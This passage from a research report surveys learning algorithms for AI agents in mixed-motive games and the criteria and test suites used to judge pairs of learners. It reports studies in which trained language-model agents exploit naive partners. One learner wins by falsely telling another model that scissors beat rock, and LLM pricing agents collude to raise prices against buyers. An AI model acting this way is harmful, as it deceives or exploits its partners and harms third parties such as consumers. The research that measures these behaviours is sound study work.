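Even when every agent is honest, the outcome with the highest joint welfare can be poor for one of them. Which outcome that is also depends on how the agents' utilities are scaled. Halving all of agent 2's utilities in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not change its preferences, but mutual cooperation would then total 0.75, and the outcome where only agent 1 defects would total 0.8. The rule would lead agent 2 to cooperate with a defector and earn nothing, although it could guarantee itself 0.1 by defecting.

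Kiremitci and colleagues' algorithm provides a partial safeguard by letting each agent set a minimum utility and never send a 1 unless it gets more than that. In the rescaled game, a minimum of 0.05 for agent 2 would exclude the outcomes that give it nothing, and mutual cooperation would have the highest total of the remaining outcomes. In the original game, the same minimum for agent 1 would stop the false signals described above from working, but only by blocking every joint signal and leaving both agents without points. Honest agents also collect no points if no outcome meets all of their minimums.

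*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) proposes a rule that favours approximate equilibria with the highest minimum utility, meaning those in which the worst-off agent does best. Each agent forms beliefs about the others' strategies and tests them against the actions it observes. It explores more often when its own utility is low, so an equilibrium that gives one agent low utility is less likely to last. If one equilibrium gives two agents utilities of 0.9 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.5 each, the rule favours the second, although its total is lower.

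This rule doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Agents can also manipulate it if they can choose how their utility affects their exploration. Yang and Wu show that an agent can steer the selection towards the equilibria it prefers by always acting as if it were less satisfied than the others. In the example with two equilibria, the agent that stands to get 0.9 could do this and leave the other with 0.2.

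## Experiments with reinforcement learners and language models

Developers train most current agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarding ones. In a common form, the policy-gradient method, the agent's rule for choosing actions (its policy) depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of play, the algorithm shifts these parameters slightly in the direction that should raise the agent's own reward. In mixed-motive games, two such learners often end up with low rewards unless at least one accounts for the other's learning.

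An agent can also adapt to its partner while its parameters stay fixed. Tit-for-tat does this with a fixed rule, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last action. A language model can also react to its partner's earlier actions if its prompt includes the previous rounds. In most of the experiments below, the agents learn during training and then play test games with fixed parameters.

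### How independent learners come to defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round, so the agents could learn tit-for-tat. But when each agent treated the other's policy as fixed, they learned to defect. Over 50 training runs, they averaged −1.98 per round.

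A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x after a round in which agent 2 cooperated, and never otherwise. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, so the long-run average payoffs are

V₁ = −2 − xy + 2y for agent 1, and

V₂ = −2 − y + 2xy for agent 2.

If x is above 0.5, agent 2 gains by cooperating more, which also helps agent 1. But an independent learner holds y fixed when it computes its update, and with y fixed, raising x only costs agent 1 money. Agent 1 therefore lowers x. Once x falls below 0.5, agent 2 does better by cooperating less, and both end up defecting.

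Language models often start out more cooperative, but this kind of training removes the difference. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In all five runs, both copies ended up earning 1.00 per round, the payoff for mutual defection in this version of the game.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models across three games. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other, but each agent sees only its own hand. The agents exchange messages, and then each states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the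 coins in proportion to their requests.

If both agents always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other. Since the roles vary between rounds, each agent averages 27.5. If the agent that values the coins less always lets the other take all ten, each averages 50. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

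### Taking the other agent's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues' method, called LOLA, adds a term to agent 1's update for its effect on what agent 2 will learn next. An independent learner changes its parameters by s₁ × ∇₁V₁, where s₁ is its step size and ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to agent 1's parameters. LOLA adds

s₁ × s₂ × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where s₂ is the step size agent 1 assumes for agent 2. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

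In the simplified game, let x = 0.4, y = 0.5 and s₂ = 0.5. The ordinary part of agent 1's update is −0.5 times its step size, so an independent learner would reciprocate less. The extra term is 0.5 × (2 − 0.4) × 2 = 1.6 times the step size, bringing the total to +1.1 times the step size. Agent 1 therefore reciprocates more, and once x passes 0.5, agent 2's learning leads it to cooperate.

In the full game, two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 over 50 runs, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also tested mixed pairs:

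| First agent and second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and independent | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent that switches to LOLA does better whichever of the first two methods its partner uses, and its partner gains as well. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA and tries to exploit it, but both do slightly worse as a result. This tests only one kind of exploitation, and Foerster and colleagues note that an adversary searching more widely might find a way to exploit a LOLA learner.

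These agents have much more information than the bandit learners in Donahue and colleagues' model. They have the other agent's parameters and can calculate both agents' expected rewards. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens without access to those parameters in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Over ten runs, independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour.

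The two agents together gain 1 point when one of them collects a coin of its own colour and lose 1 when the colour doesn't match. Their combined average per coin is therefore 0 for the independent learners, 0.6 for LOLA with full access and 0.2 for LOLA with inferred policies. Most of LOLA's benefit in this game depended on information that a separately built partner might not provide.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can steer the other without adjusting to being steered itself. The agents can then move away from a stable point where they should have settled. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA corrects the inconsistent assumption, while the method in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) blends LOLA with a more stable rule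 that has convergence guarantees.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the idea. Their method uses each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turns out for an agent than its policy's average. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage is positive. For agent 1 at time t, Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage with

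A₁(t) + βλ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier times k of λ^(t−k) × A₁(k)].

Here λ is a discount factor that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets is positive if the interaction has recently gone well for agent 1.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2, and let βλ be 0.5. If the sum is +2, the extra term is +1 and the total is +0.5, so agent 1 learns to help. If the sum is −2, the extra term is −1 and the total is −1.5, so agent 1 learns to withhold help. Agent 1 therefore learns to reward partners that have treated it well and punish those that haven't.

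Piche and colleagues used this method to train Qwen 2.5 7B, with eight runs per game. They compared it with greedy agents, which learned from their own rewards, and cooperative agents, which learned from the sum of both rewards. In Trust-and-Split, the average payoffs per round were as follows:

| First agent and second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
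| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the total reward do best together but lose badly to a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earn less together but are much better protected against greedy partners. However, they take more than their fair share from a partner that always cooperates.

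Individual runs also varied widely around the average of 41.6. Piche and colleagues report that two of their eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 each in this game, the other six averaged about 46. The method is sensitive to other training details too. In a second game, where agents divide hats, books and balls without talking, it raised each agent's payoff from about 82 to about 110, but only if the agents also practised against older versions of themselves. When they tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs failed and the model began producing malformed text.

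They then tested whether a new learner could exploit a fixed partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the learner was winning after about 50 training steps, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. In eight runs against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. In Yu and Chen's example from an earlier section, the agent that stayed fixed did better than the one that adapted. These tests show that, to do well, a fixed agent also needs a policy that makes cooperation its partner's best response.

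Advantage Alignment needs both agents' rewards during training, because its extra term includes the other agent's advantage. After training, the model acts only on what it observes. A designer could therefore train it in simulation and deploy it with an unknown partner. But two separate agents that see only their own rewards couldn't use the method to learn from each other during play.

### Steering a partner for one's own benefit

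An agent that accounts for its partner's learning doesn't always help the partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a language model, which they call a shaper, to influence an independent learner that updates its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper receives a running count of past outcomes across five episodes and updates only after the fifth, so its training rewards actions that change how the learner behaves later.

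After training, each pair played 100 test games. The table shows average payoffs per round, taken over five runs for pairs with a shaper and five or ten runs for pairs of independent learners.

| Game | Two independent learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
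| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Stag Hunt, hunting a stag gives both agents the highest reward, but only if they do it together, while hunting a hare is safe. The learners usually settled on hares without the shaper, but the shaper led them to hunt the stag. In Chicken, each agent wants to drive straight while the other swerves. When two independent learners played, either one could end up going straight, but the shaper made sure that it was the one that did.

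The most worrying result for the learner is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The total payoff rose from 2.00 to 4.06, but the learner's own payoff fell by 90%, far below its maximin value of 1, which it could have secured by always defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally shifted slowly to defecting almost all the time. Learners that started out less cooperative took longer to exploit but ended up almost as badly off. The two models were no longer training in the test games, so it is unclear how long the exploitation would last if the learner kept updating.

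Changing the shaper's goal changed the outcome. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, the pair cooperated and the learner got 2.86. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated and the learner defected. An agent rewarded for the total has no reason to punish a partner that takes advantage of it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem that arises when a partner learns from many games at once. Suppose the partner updates after a batch of 100 games. Defecting in one of them gains an agent 1 point but makes the partner slightly less cooperative, which lowers the agent's score by 0.02 in each of the next 100 games. An algorithm that tracks only the game where the agent defected would record a gain of 0.98, even though the agent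 loses 1 point across all the games.

The update used by Meulemans and colleagues credits each action with its reward in the current game plus the later rewards across the whole batch. It works without access to the partner's policy or learning rule, which makes it better suited than LOLA to separately built agents. They report cooperation and high returns in standard social dilemmas, including one that requires long sequences of coordinated moves. They also observe that, in earlier work, adding one learning-aware agent to a group of independent learners often improved the results for everyone. LOLA's partner did benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the shaper's partner lost heavily in the same kind of game, possibly because LOLA looks only one learning step ahead while the shaper plans over several.

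### Choosing what both agents should do

In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), agents look for the action they would want everyone to take, which economists call a Kantian equilibrium. Each agent estimates the long-run reward for each action if all agents chose it. After each round, the agent sees its own reward and a single bit that shows whether everyone chose the same action. If they did, it updates its estimate for that action in the usual way for Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Otherwise, it leaves its estimates unchanged.

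The researchers tested this on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while one round of mutual defection followed by cooperation is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The comparison excludes the outcome where one agent defects alone, because the actions don't match. In all five runs, both agents learned to cooperate, while two ordinary Q-learners learned to defect.

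The other agent affects how often a Kant-Q agent updates but not the average value it is estimating. This avoids the problem that misled the leader in the ExploreThenCommit example. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that every agent's estimates converge to the same values.

Agents match actions by chance less often as the number of agents and choices grows. In a simulated fishery with five agents and eight possible catches, agents that explored independently seldom matched, and the fish stock usually collapsed within a year. Giving the agents a shared random seed solved this by making them all try the same action at the same time. They then learned to keep the lake full of fish, and each caught 120 tons a year. Ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. Agents trained on the group's average reward caught nearly as much as those with the shared seed, averaging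 113 tons each, but divided the catch less equally.

The method only works in symmetric games, where the agents have the same actions and get equal rewards when they choose the same one. This rules out most of the pairs this report covers. The method also relies on the partner using the same reasoning. A Kant-Q agent facing a permanent defector never experiences mutual cooperation, so its estimate for cooperation stays at its starting value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agent will keep cooperating if that value is above 10 and learn to defect if it is below 10. Bharadwaj and colleagues used starting values between 0 and 1, so their agents would protect themselves in this game, but only because of that choice.

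### When agents disagree about what is fair

In an asymmetric game, two agents can both want to cooperate and still disagree about how. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this with a variant of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Agent 2 chooses Bach | Agent 2 chooses Stravinsky |
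|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose Bach, the total payoff is higher, 5 rather than 4. If both choose Stravinsky, the worse-off agent gets more, 2 rather than 1. Tossing a shared coin to decide gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises their product, another common standard of fairness. Each choice follows a reasonable principle, but if agent 1 tries to maximise the total and agent 2 tries to maximise the worse-off agent's payoff, both get nothing. Two Kant-Q agents would also get nothing, because agent 1 earns more when both choose Bach and agent 2 earns more when both choose Stravinsky.

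Stastny and colleagues tested agents with the partners they had trained with and with agents from other training runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs still cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to do so. In the concert game, each pair learned an efficient outcome, but different pairs sometimes learned different ones, so agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate.

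They found the same problem in a version of the Coin Game where the most productive coin benefits one agent more than the other. The agents used a form of tit-for-tat that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and punishes departures from it. Some aimed for the highest total reward, and others also penalised inequality. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by one of these measures, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

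| First agent's aim | Second agent's aim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 0.82 |
| Less inequality | Less inequality | 0.95 |
| Total | Less inequality | 0.12 |
| Less inequality | Total | 0.92 |
| Total | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Less inequality | 0.91 |

Disagreement was very harmful when only the disadvantaged agent favored compensation, but almost harmless when only the advantaged agent did. A likely explanation is that conflict arises only if the disadvantaged agent takes compensation that the other considers unjustified. If it doesn't ask for any, its partner has no reason to punish it.

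In the last two rows, one agent can accept either standard. It first checks whether its partner is following a different idea of fairness, and if so, it may change its own standard instead of punishing. This avoids most of the loss, but a partner that won't change its standard can exploit the flexible agent. In the concert game, a flexible agent 2 gets 1 instead of 2 when agent 1 insists on Bach.

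Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose agent 1's policy comes from an equilibrium built around Bach, and agent 2's from one built around Stravinsky. When the two policies meet, agent 1 can't earn more than the 2 it gets in the Stravinsky equilibrium. Otherwise, it could gain by switching to its Bach policy there, and that wouldn't be an equilibrium. For the same reason, agent 2 can't earn more than the 1 it gets in the Bach equilibrium. Together they earn at most 3, which is less than in either equilibrium, and they may earn nothing.

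Stastny and colleagues chose training settings that worked best for agents trained together, and discarded some runs that learned a different standard from the intended one. These choices make the contrast between the standards clearer than it might be in practice. The agents also knew each other's rewards, so their failures came from disagreement about fairness rather than from misunderstanding what the other wanted.

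The more recent language-model experiments don't test this problem well. Piche and colleagues always paired agents from training runs with the same random seed. In their item-dividing game, all the items together are worth the same to both agents, and in Trust-and-Split each agent has the higher-value role half the time on average. Giving each item to the agent who values it more is therefore efficient and gives both agents roughly equal payoffs. Two separately trained agents with different standards of fairness could do much worse when one of them stands to gain more than the other.

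### Sellers that profit at buyers' expense

In some games, two agents that learn to cooperate harm people outside the game. One example is the two-firm market from the section on strategic choice, where the firms can cooperate by restricting output. The table compares this arrangement with competition when each firm's cost is 0.5 per unit. The buyers' benefit is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

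| | Price | Each firm's profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Both restrict output | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The firms gain 0.007 between them, while the buyers lose 0.024. Each firm could raise its profit further, to 0.035, by producing more while the other holds back. For the firms, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which competing is defection. A learning rule that helps agents escape mutual defection could therefore help firms keep prices high.

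Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that Q-learning sellers in simulated markets can learn to charge more than the competitive price without being instructed to collude. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such algorithms are difficult to use in real markets because they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them.

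Language models remove the first obstacle, because they can set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. These agents respond to past prices and profits in their prompts, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected prices. Part of the explanation was that the models were wary of starting a price war. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions.

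Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of each of several products to supply, and tended to specialise in different ones. Both sellers can then do well by every measure that counts only their own utilities, including regret and joint welfare. A regulator judging the outcome would also have to count the buyers' losses.

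### People paired with machines

When one of the agents is a person, a designer can choose only the other agent's learning rule. Crandall and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, tested an algorithm that learns during play by choosing among a set of strategies and can exchange short messages with its partner, such as proposals and complaints. With these messages, the algorithm cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. Without them, it cooperated with people much less reliably, although it could still learn from their actions. The messages aren't binding, so they probably help by making the algorithm's intentions easier to understand.

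*Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired people with a fixed language model. It found that models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination, like Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4 got better results, including better coordination with human players, when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The model adapted only through the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, so any lasting learning was by the human players.

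## Criteria and test suites for judging pairs of learners

The experiments in the last section used different games, partners and scores, so their results are hard to compare. A fair comparison needs a standard for each agent, a way to score two utilities at once, and a choice of partners to test against.

### Powers and Shoham's criteria

*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) proposes three requirements for a learning algorithm's average payoff in a repeated game, each allowing a small shortfall, ε.

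- Targeted optimality: against any opponent from a chosen class, the agent earns within ε of what the best response to that opponent would earn.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the agent earns within ε of a minimum. To find it, take the Nash equilibria, where neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, and discard any that another equilibrium Pareto-dominates. The minimum is the agent's lowest payoff in those that remain.
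- Safety: against any opponent, the agent earns within ε of its maximin value.

The algorithm must meet these requirements with high probability after a reasonable number of rounds. Powers and Shoham present an algorithm that does so when the chosen class is stationary opponents, which draw their actions from the same distribution every round. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of the payoffs, ε is the permitted shortfall and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With a range of 4, a shortfall of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 1.28 million rounds, ignoring the constant factor.

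How a learner is judged depends heavily on the choice of opponents. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) use the Prisoner's Dilemma to criticise external regret, which holds the opponent's behaviour fixed. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Defecting is the best response to every stationary opponent. But tit-for-tat isn't stationary, and against it steady cooperation earns 3 while steady defection earns about 1. The paper extends the criteria to opponents that adapt but have limited memory.

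An algorithm can meet the compatibility requirement and still do badly against its copy. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so an algorithm that earns 1 against its copy passes, even though both could earn 3. Powers and Shoham's algorithm would also earn about 1, because every strategy it chooses from amounts to defecting or nearly so. The two report that another learner, Hyper-Q, did slightly better in self-play by occasionally reaching high-welfare outcomes that their algorithm doesn't consider.

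The criteria also protect only the agent that uses the algorithm, so a learner can meet all three while pushing a naive partner below the partner's maximin value. The criteria assume that both agents know the game and see each other's actions, but Donahue and colleagues' bandit learners have to discover their own rewards from noisy observations.

### Scoring two utilities at once

Three pairs of agents playing the concert game from the last section show how much the choice of score matters. If both agents in a pair choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get 0. The first pair always chooses Bach, and the second always chooses Stravinsky. The third alternates between the two but fails to meet in one round out of ten, so its average payoffs are 2.7 and 1.35.

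All three pairs satisfy the compatibility requirement, which asks for only 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. Four other scores can separate them:

- Distance from the Pareto frontier. The frontier is the set of Pareto-efficient average payoffs, here the straight line between the payoffs of the two concerts.
- Welfare ratio. This is the sum of the two payoffs divided by the highest possible sum.
- Lower normalised utility. Each agent's payoff is rescaled so that its worst outcome in the game counts as 0 and its best as 1, and the score is the lower of the two results.
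- Nash bargaining product. This multiplies the two agents' gains over a baseline, usually what each would get without an agreement.

The table gives distances in normalised utilities and includes two baselines for the Nash product. If the agents can randomise, the maximin values are 1.33 for agent 1 and 0.67 for agent 2.

| Score | Always Bach | Always Stravinsky | Alternate, with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
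| Payoffs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.7, 1.35 |
| Distance from the frontier (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Welfare ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Lower payoff, not normalised | 1 | 2 | 1.35 |
| Lower normalised utility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Nash product above maximin values | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Nash product above lowest payoffs | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.65 |

Bach has the highest welfare, Stravinsky has the highest minimum payoff, and the alternating pair has the highest normalised minimum. The alternating pair is farthest from the frontier, although it gives agent 1 more than Stravinsky does and agent 2 more than Bach does. Its rank on the Nash product depends on the baseline.

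Doubling all of agent 2's payoffs would make Bach and Stravinsky tie on welfare, but the rankings by normalised minimum and Nash product would stay the same. However, normalising makes a score depend on extreme outcomes that may never occur. If the game had another outcome that gave agent 2 ten points and agent 1 zero, agent 2's normalised utilities would shrink, and Stravinsky would have the highest normalised minimum.

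A welfare ratio also needs a sensible zero point. In Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, so a ratio of summed payoffs would score defection twice as high as cooperation. This problem can be avoided by measuring each agent's gain over its initial holdings. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) defines payouts this way in a game where agents trade chips that they value differently, and computes an upper bound on performance from a Pareto-optimal allocation.

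*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) evaluates proposed agreements by their average distance from the frontier, their Nash product relative to the best possible one, and how often both agents get at least what they would have without an agreement. The last measure would identify proposals that score well on efficiency but that one side should refuse.

In many standard games, the choice of score makes little difference. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on six kinds of two-player game, compared total welfare, the lower payoff and the Nash product. The same outcomes were best under all three scores in 90% of scenarios, and the scores differed only in Chicken. They wouldn't agree in games like the concert example. Very different pairs of payoffs can have the same score, so a test should publish both agents' payoffs alongside its score.

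### Copies, strangers and exploiters

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) defines three tests that differ in the agent's partner. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent. In cross-play within an algorithm, the partner comes from a separate training run of the same algorithm. In cross-play between algorithms, the partner was trained with a different algorithm. These definitions are for cooperative games with one shared score. When the agents have separate utilities, each test produces two payoffs, and in an asymmetric game each agent also needs to play both roles.

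Self-play results can hide how an agent treats other kinds of agent. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a rule called DUOS, which adjusts an agent's policy after every 20-round match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. Against an independent learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds by the end, while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. With the usual payoffs, where mutual defection gives each player 1, those rates give DUOS about 4.4 per round and its partner about 0.6, less than the partner could secure by always defecting.

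Self-play also has little relevance to pairs such as a film service and its user, because neither will ever interact with a copy of itself.

Cross-play with separately trained partners reveals mismatched conventions, like those Stastny and colleagues found in the concert game. The results depend on which partners take part. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, DUOS came third, averaging 1.52 per round. Without SHAPER, an entrant that nearly always drove straight, DUOS came first with 1.81.

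An agent's average score over partners can also disagree with its results against each partner. DUOS had the highest average in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. In the Stag Hunt it beat every partner but had only the fifth-highest average, because the other agents coordinated on the stag more often and so earned more. The average is better for judging utility, since an agent that beats its partner by 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than it would if both earned 3.

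The third kind of test trains a new agent to exploit the one under test. Lee and colleagues let the exploiter see DUOS's current policy and choose its own policy after DUOS had updated. Training DUOS against such exploiters reduced its exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144. In that game, DUOS loses whatever the exploiter gains. In a mixed-motive game, an exploiter that maximises its own reward may find that cooperation earns it the most, as happened with Piche and colleagues' fixed agents. The test would then not show how the agent fares against a partner willing to give up reward to harm it. Even if training finds no successful exploiter, a better search might.

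### What current suites test

Powers and Shoham ran an early broad tournament with games from GAMUT, which generates many types of game, including coordination games, zero-sum games and random payoff tables. Eleven algorithms played one another and themselves for 200,000 rounds. Their new algorithm did best against every opponent except itself. The published averages cover only the last 20,000 rounds, so they leave out what the agents lost while learning.

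*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind suite that tests how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Agents train freely in each environment, then play with partners they have never met. They cannot learn during the test, although a policy with memory can still react to what a partner has done. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others, and in a third kind every player is a copy of the same agent. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward.

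*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 environments and 250 scenarios and added asymmetric roles. Its version of Bach or Stravinsky pays 3 to the agent that gets its preferred composer and 2 to the other, so both concerts have the same total, minimum and product of payoffs. The game tests whether an agent can adapt to a stubborn or turn-taking partner, but not whether two agents with different ideas of fairness can agree.

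Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents, not counting their partners' rewards. In one Chicken scenario, a tested agent joins seven others that always yield. If it yields too, it and its partner get 3 each. If it plays aggressively, it gets 5 and its partner gets 2, so it scores higher even though its partner is worse off. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the partners' rewards, and how equally they are distributed, as secondary scores.

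Recent suites for language models cover a wider range of social situations but measure utility less directly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents haggled over prices, organised strikes, negotiated alliances, chose pubs with friends and played social dilemmas in a reality show. In the final tests, which used new scenarios and partners, they averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational agent" baseline. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting.

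The contest bases its scores on the share of players who cooperate jointly, which avoids comparing utilities between agents. That makes sense when everyone agrees on what cooperation is. But two agents can cooperate fully and still split the gains very unequally, as the pair that always chooses Bach does.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 24 mixed-motive games, from one-round choices to group dilemmas and games with hidden roles. It scored each model's actions, stated reasoning and messages separately. This can expose a model that cooperates while planning to exploit its partner later, which a short test that measured only payoffs would miss. But the scores describe individual models and don't show what both members of a pair earned. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning and was also one of the models tested, which could bias the comparison.

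*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) rates agreements among five or six parties by the sum, minimum and product of the parties' utilities, which comes closer to scoring those utilities together.

The table compares the main suites on the points that matter most for pairs of learners.

| Suite | Do agents learn during the test? | Are utilities asymmetric? | Does it report the partner's payoff? |
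|---|---|---|---|
| GAMUT tournament | Yes | In some games | Only in averages across games |
| Melting Pot 2.0 | No, but they can use memory | In some games | As an optional secondary score |
| Concordia contest | No, but they can use memory | In some environments | Not in the main score |
| M3-Bench | Only from the record of play | In some games | No |
| Lee and colleagues' tournament | Yes, over 50 matches | Only in matching pennies | Not in the main score, but in a supplement |

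Garcia Segura and colleagues list both agents' payoffs in their tests of language models that shape a partner's learning, so reporting both is practical.

### What the theory suggests a suite should include

None of these works sets out a test suite for pairs of learners with unrelated goals. The requirements below are inferred from the theory in earlier sections, mainly from the ways learning can fail, as shown by Donahue and colleagues and by Yu and Chen.

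The most obvious gap is near-ties that matter to only one agent. L*, the largest ratio between the two agents' differences in value, measures how severe they are. In the payoff tables behind the standard games, it is low:

| Game | L* |
|---|---|
| Melting Pot 2.0, Bach or Stravinsky | 1.5 |
| Melting Pot 2.0, Chicken | 2.5 |
| Powers and Shoham, Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 |
| Powers and Shoham, Chicken | 4 |

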